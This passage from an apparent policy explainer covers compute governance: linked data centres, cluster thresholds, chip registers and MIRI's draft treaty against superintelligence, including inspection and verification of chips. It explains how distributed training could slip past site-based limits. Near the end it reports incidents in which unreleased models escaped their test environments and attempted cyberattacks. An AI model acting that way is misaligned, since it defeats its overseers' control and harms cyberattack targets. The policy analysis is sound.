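Leading companies can avoid most of this loss by buying much faster connections. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. Its report on the model, quoted in *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, describes a network fast enough for the usual method, in which all copies of the model stay synchronised. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that it is unclear how many sites Google used and how far apart they were.

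Microsoft has linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, to work as one system, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager described "a network of sites supporting that one job". Light takes about 6 milliseconds to travel 700 miles through fibre, which is a small delay if each training step lasts several seconds. Microsoft added more than 120,000 miles of fibre in the United States in a year, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025).

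Smaller customers can now buy a similar service. In October 2026, WhiteFibre began selling access to two data centres 83 kilometres apart that work as a single cluster (Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). Companies pursue such projects mainly because it is hard to find enough power in one place. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join clusters in different regions.

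Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines a much larger system, with 10 gigawatts of power at 23 sites across the eastern United States. Each site would use the spare capacity of an existing gas power plant, and a 4,800-kilometre fibre network would connect them all. The system could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times the size of Grok 4's, in about 100 days.

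Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters and an update about every five seconds. To lose no more than 5% of the time, the sites must exchange their gradients within a quarter of a second:

- At two bytes per parameter, the gradients come to about 1.15 × 10^15 bits. A connection of 6 × 10^15 bits a second would send them in about 0.19 seconds.
- The signal needs another 0.024 seconds to travel 4,800 kilometres.

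The total is about 0.22 seconds. Such a connection would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Even if the chips did no useful work during the exchanges, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough electricity. A network of sites has more connections that can fail, and its builders need permits from many local authorities. A legal limit on single sites would take away the choice to avoid these problems.

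### Few large sites and many small ones

Under a limit of 50,000 H100s per site, a developer could assemble enough chips for a frontier run by connecting six sites with fibre.

Inspectors could still find the sites. The 23 sites Epoch AI describes would use an average of about 435 megawatts each, nearly as much as the Johor data centre that ranks fifth in Epoch's database. The builders would also have to lay thousands of kilometres of cable, mostly along major roads. A government could add up the sites if it could see all of them and find out who uses them.

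When training is spread across many small sites, the sites are hard to notice because they can look like ordinary commercial buildings and don't need special fibre. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) modelled this kind of training and found that thresholds based only on the size of each site can be undermined.

The developer still has to obtain all the chips, and probably needs more than it would for a single cluster. China's government can approve as many sites and cables as it likes, so the supply of chips constrains China much more than any limit on buildings.

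### Counting linked sites together

Regulators could treat connected sites as a single site, as the November 2026 rental rule does for data centres that share work over a network. This would work well for projects like Microsoft's, but it would be harder to apply to low-communication training, because regulators would have to decide which connections count.

If the rule treats sites as one cluster only when very fast, dedicated fibre links them, it misses any training that works over 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which is within the range of an ordinary business connection. If any connection counts, the rule covers almost every company with two data centres. A bank that keeps a backup system in another city could exceed the limit without training a model. Some cloud companies might disconnect their sites to stay below the limit, which would leave their customers with less protection against failures.

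A narrower rule could count only the chips that one organisation uses for the same training run. Honest developers already have records of this, so complying would take them little work, but a dishonest developer could report one run as several smaller ones. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) distinguishes runs that one company controls across many sites, such as GPT-4.5's, from runs in which many parties take part, such as INTELLECT-1's. The narrower rule suits the first kind much better, because when dozens of independent owners contribute, it is unclear who should report the total.

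### Tracking chips instead of buildings

A register of chips would avoid the problem of defining a site. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global register, records of every change of owner, identity checks on buyers and location checks after sale. At $34,000 each, 270,000 H100s cost about $9.2 billion, however many buildings the buyer spreads them across.

Such a register would show who owns the chips but not how they are used, so Rahman also recommends encouraging whistleblowers and tracing payments through forensic accounting. A project worth billions of dollars needs suppliers and engineers, some of whom will probably understand its purpose. The register would also be incomplete from the start, because smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of chips.

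Large cloud companies already track their equipment, so registering it would add little to their costs. A university with 40 chips would have to report purchases, repairs and moves that nobody checks today. Selling used chips would take longer, and foreign owners would have to tell an outside authority where their computers are. Exempting small owners would spare them this work but would also leave out the groups that pool their chips over the internet.

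### Adding memory to the threshold

Rahman also recommends registering clusters that exceed a memory limit, even if their computing power is below the threshold. In basic DiLoCo, each site has to hold a full copy of the model and its working data. A site's memory therefore limits the size of the model it can help to train, which a threshold based on computing power alone does not measure.

Al Ramiah and colleagues argue against using memory speed or connection speed as the main trigger for regulation, because these measures are complicated and vary too much. Their objection applies less to a limit on the amount of memory, which is easy to find in a chip's specifications. But that limit could still be evaded, since researchers have trained a model with 8 billion parameters by giving each participant only part of it.

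A limit on total memory would mainly burden people who run finished models, because they often need a lot of memory and relatively little arithmetic. A thousand H100s have 80,000 gigabytes of memory. If that were the limit, a hospital running a large model on its own premises could have only 567 H200s, even though an H200 does arithmetic no faster than an H100. Regulators would also have to raise the limit regularly as manufacturers added memory to their chips.

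## A proposed treaty to limit clusters in every country

The American rules limit other countries' clusters while American companies build the largest ones in the world. A few researchers have proposed limits that would apply to every country, including the United States. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban large training runs everywhere and put nearly every AI cluster under international inspection.

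MIRI is concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. Its researchers think that developers could lose control of such a system and that this could kill everyone. If they are right, a cluster in the United States is as dangerous as one in China.

### Limits on training

The draft treaty sets these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | no approval needed |
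| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | inspectors must approve it and may monitor it |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | banned |

These limits are very low by current standards. Llama 2 70B, from 2023, took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train and would barely have been legal. DeepSeek's V3 took three to four times the maximum, and GPT-5 took 66 times the maximum.

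Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting training computation instead. They set the maximum slightly below the amount needed to train the leading open models of August 2025, to leave some margin in case training methods improve.

The limit on further training deals with the 50 to 100 models that developers had already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these are public, so governments can't stop people from running them but could prevent large modifications. The lowest threshold, 10^22 FLOP, is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models trained with that much compute had so far appeared harmless.

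### Why 16 chips

The treaty would cover any cluster with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, were linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or shared a job over any network. The last condition would cover groups that train models over the internet.

The number 16 follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation:

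16 chips × 1,979 trillion operations a second × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second

At that speed, 16 chips reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. On the more cautious assumptions used earlier for H100s, they would take 18 days and five years. An unregistered cluster could therefore carry out a run that requires approval, but a banned run would be impractical.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which keeps the same thresholds, estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the 16-chip threshold equals roughly 50 to 160 home computers. A lower threshold would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily but would struggle to find those with fewer than 100.

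### Comparison with the American thresholds

| Rule | Threshold in H100s | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 | the owner must register the cluster and accept inspection |
| Rental rule of November 2026 | about 758 | supplying chips for Chinese users requires a licence |
| US supercomputer definition | 1,493 | supplying China requires a licence, usually refused |
| Diffusion Rule's basic national quota | 50,000 | BIS would have refused further licences |

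The American rules are meant to keep rivals behind. A Chinese company with 758 H100s is far behind one with a million, and the gap widens as the largest clusters grow, so Washington can safely ignore many small clusters. MIRI wants to stop anyone from building AI that reaches a certain level of ability, however many chips others have, so small clusters matter too. A developer with 758 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 38 days.

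Because its purpose is different, the treaty would also allow some military uses that export rules are meant to prevent. The Chinese military laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 would not have had to register them, because the treaty would cover only clusters of more than sixteen. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, so it does not need to stop an army from adapting an existing model to study radar images.

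### Gathering the chips

Every country would have to find its covered clusters and bring them into declared sites. An appendix to the draft starts with the largest:

- **Day 1:** clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents
- **Day 10:** more than 1,000
- **Day 100:** more than 100
- **Year 2:** all the rest

This timetable conflicts with the treaty's main text, which gives countries only 120 days to finish. Two years seems more realistic for the smallest clusters.

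Large data centres could stay where they are, under their existing owners, once inspectors had installed monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely. Governments could buy the chips or subsidise the electricity to encourage this. Each country would update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

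Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site. Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy these chips, which would give them a reason to join.

### Who would inspect

A new technical body would coordinate the work under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to show inspectors its code and data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing.

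Inspectors would monitor declared sites with cameras and by measuring power use and network traffic, and could rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Both governments would also keep using their own intelligence services, and treaty members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

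The draft allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" of suspected secret sites in each country per year, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled this provision on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty's council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters vote.

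### How members would answer violations

Members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft allows cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres, including those of countries that never joined. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its covered clusters.

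Any member with "credible evidence" could order a strike, and the council would review it afterwards. Other members would promise not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences. They base the right to strike on self-defence under the UN Charter. But the Charter refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training a model is one.

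The threat is believable against a small country but much less so against the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons and either could block a council finding against itself.

### Why the draft also restricts research

A limit on computation becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. With today's methods, 1,000 hidden H100s would take more than five years to train a model like GPT-5. After two years of improvement at that rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about seven months.

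The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on more efficient AI chips and on training methods that could evade inspection. Officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to make this practical. But a few people can develop a new idea, and their work produces no heat that a satellite could detect, so the research restrictions would probably be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce.

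### The "pause button"

In June 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a second design called a Compute Pause Button. It would rely more on controls built into chips, such as expiring licences, and on the global chip register discussed earlier. Governments could also set production quotas for chips and require cloud companies to check customers' identities.

The proposal compares its approach to a tax system. A government defines what people owe, has employers withhold it from wages, and later audits the accounts. Likewise, regulators would set a limit on computation, chips would stop work that exceeded it, and auditors would look for evasion.

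One part of the design, model locking, applies after training. Chips would encrypt a new model's parameters, and nobody could run the model outside approved machines until an oversight body released the key. This would make a stolen model useless to the thief, but it would not stop the developer from misusing the model internally.

Al Ramiah and colleagues do not choose a final threshold. They cite examples from other regulatory proposals, including 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster (about 100,000 H100s). They suggest that experts lower the limit whenever a new model matches an older one's test results with less computation.

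The pause button would be less disruptive than moving chips to declared sites, but much of it depends on hardware that does not exist yet. MIRI's draft would let inspectors start work with existing chips.

### A bill that ties exports to safeguards

In March 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed laws on AI safety, workers' share of the gains, and the effects of data centres on electricity bills and the environment. It covers sites used for AI "at scale" and any site above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or high-power racks. Twenty megawatts can run about 14,000 H100s.

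The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says this would stop a global race to build dangerous AI. The United States has no such laws itself. Few if any other countries would meet all the conditions, so the ban would probably stop sales even to Britain and Japan at first.

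Unlike the earlier export rules, the bill would restrict American companies too. But it would not bind China, which could keep building with Huawei's chips, and it does not provide for inspections abroad. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum called a moratorium a "surrender flag" to China, and most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*.

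Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a national moratorium, but Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* describes the bill as unlikely to pass.

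### Rivals' incentives to cheat

A government that obeys the treaty while its rival secretly trains a better model could lose a great deal. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained. That confidence is difficult to achieve when hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips are already in China and some of their owners are unknown.

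Scher and colleagues reply that neither side would have to trust the other, because each would have its own inspectors and spies. They also argue that cheating would be irrational, since a superintelligence built in secret would kill the cheaters too. But a leader who thought the danger was exaggerated would see cheating as a chance to gain a decisive advantage.

The treaty's low limits would give each side time to find chips the other had hidden. A thousand hidden H100s could complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, but they would need years to train a model like GPT-5 unless training methods improved.

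### The burden on research and the loss of benefits

Many ordinary projects would need permission. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, so a university would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector to do this. A laboratory with three servers of eight H100s each would have to move them to a declared site. Developers would also worry about showing their code and data to a rival country's officials, even though the inspectors could not take copies away.

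The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and does not restrict research into specific applications. These provisions would protect a team building a tool to read X-rays, but not researchers who want better general-purpose models, even for harmless reasons.

People could keep using existing models, but would lose whatever benefits better ones might bring, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, along with costs to industry and the loss of America's lead, but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at everything. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could reasonably prefer a much milder treaty.

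Critics also fear that governments would abuse the power to track researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a worse threat to freedom. They suggest narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries.

### Whether inspectors could tell what chips are doing

Ansari found that the hardware a treaty would need most, such as chips that record their own computation, is the least developed. Software can already recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar signs, but only when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the training.

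Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that independent auditors could check compliance with limits on frontier AI. Ansari considers being able to detect tampering enough. That is a reasonable standard for declared sites, but it doesn't cover chips that inspectors have never seen.

The draft also assumes that existing models are safe to run, a judgment its researchers based on the models of August 2025. That assumption now looks weaker. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes incidents in which unreleased models escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. If running such models is already dangerous, inspectors would have to monitor how people use them, which Scher and colleagues consider more invasive than monitoring training.

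### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Scher and colleagues borrow heavily from arms control, as did an earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The closest model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Advanced chips, like nuclear material, can be made in only a few factories.

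Numerical limits have precedents too. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground tests of nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits low enough that the great powers had to scrap existing warships. MIRI's limits are also below what developers have already done.

The comparison with nuclear arms control fails in several ways. Better algorithms let the same chip train a more capable model, whereas a kilogram of uranium doesn't become more explosive every year. Nuclear inspectors can look for physical traces of forbidden enrichment, but a chip looks the same after a banned training run as after a legal one. Governments agreed to limit nuclear weapons after the world had seen what a nuclear bomb does, while the danger of superintelligence is still a prediction.

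Arms control can also survive some failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it. Scher and colleagues say their treaty could not tolerate even one such failure, so they add military strikes. They cite the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. They accept that past treaties show such measures are possible but do not show that they would work for AI.

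### Prospects for a deal

The US government has chosen a much lighter approach. In September 2026 President Trump announced a voluntary safety pact with AI companies and backed more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). AI was still at the top of the agenda for his next meeting with Xi Jinping because of fears of catastrophe, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development in September.

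Salib and Goldstein argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling China's AI development to get a mutual deal. Chip export controls are an obvious way to throttle it. If Chinese chip factories are going to catch up, the United States has a reason to bargain while the threat still matters. MIRI's draft treaty might not satisfy China either, because it would cap new models everywhere but let American companies keep running the more powerful ones they already had.

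Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is ready for the full treaty and suggest starting with smaller steps. The two countries would first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and begin tracking chips. Next they would set up secure communication channels, announce large training runs in advance, and confidentially share the locations and sizes of their main data centres every year. Each side could already check the largest sites on the other's list against satellite images. The countries would negotiate binding limits only after taking these steps.
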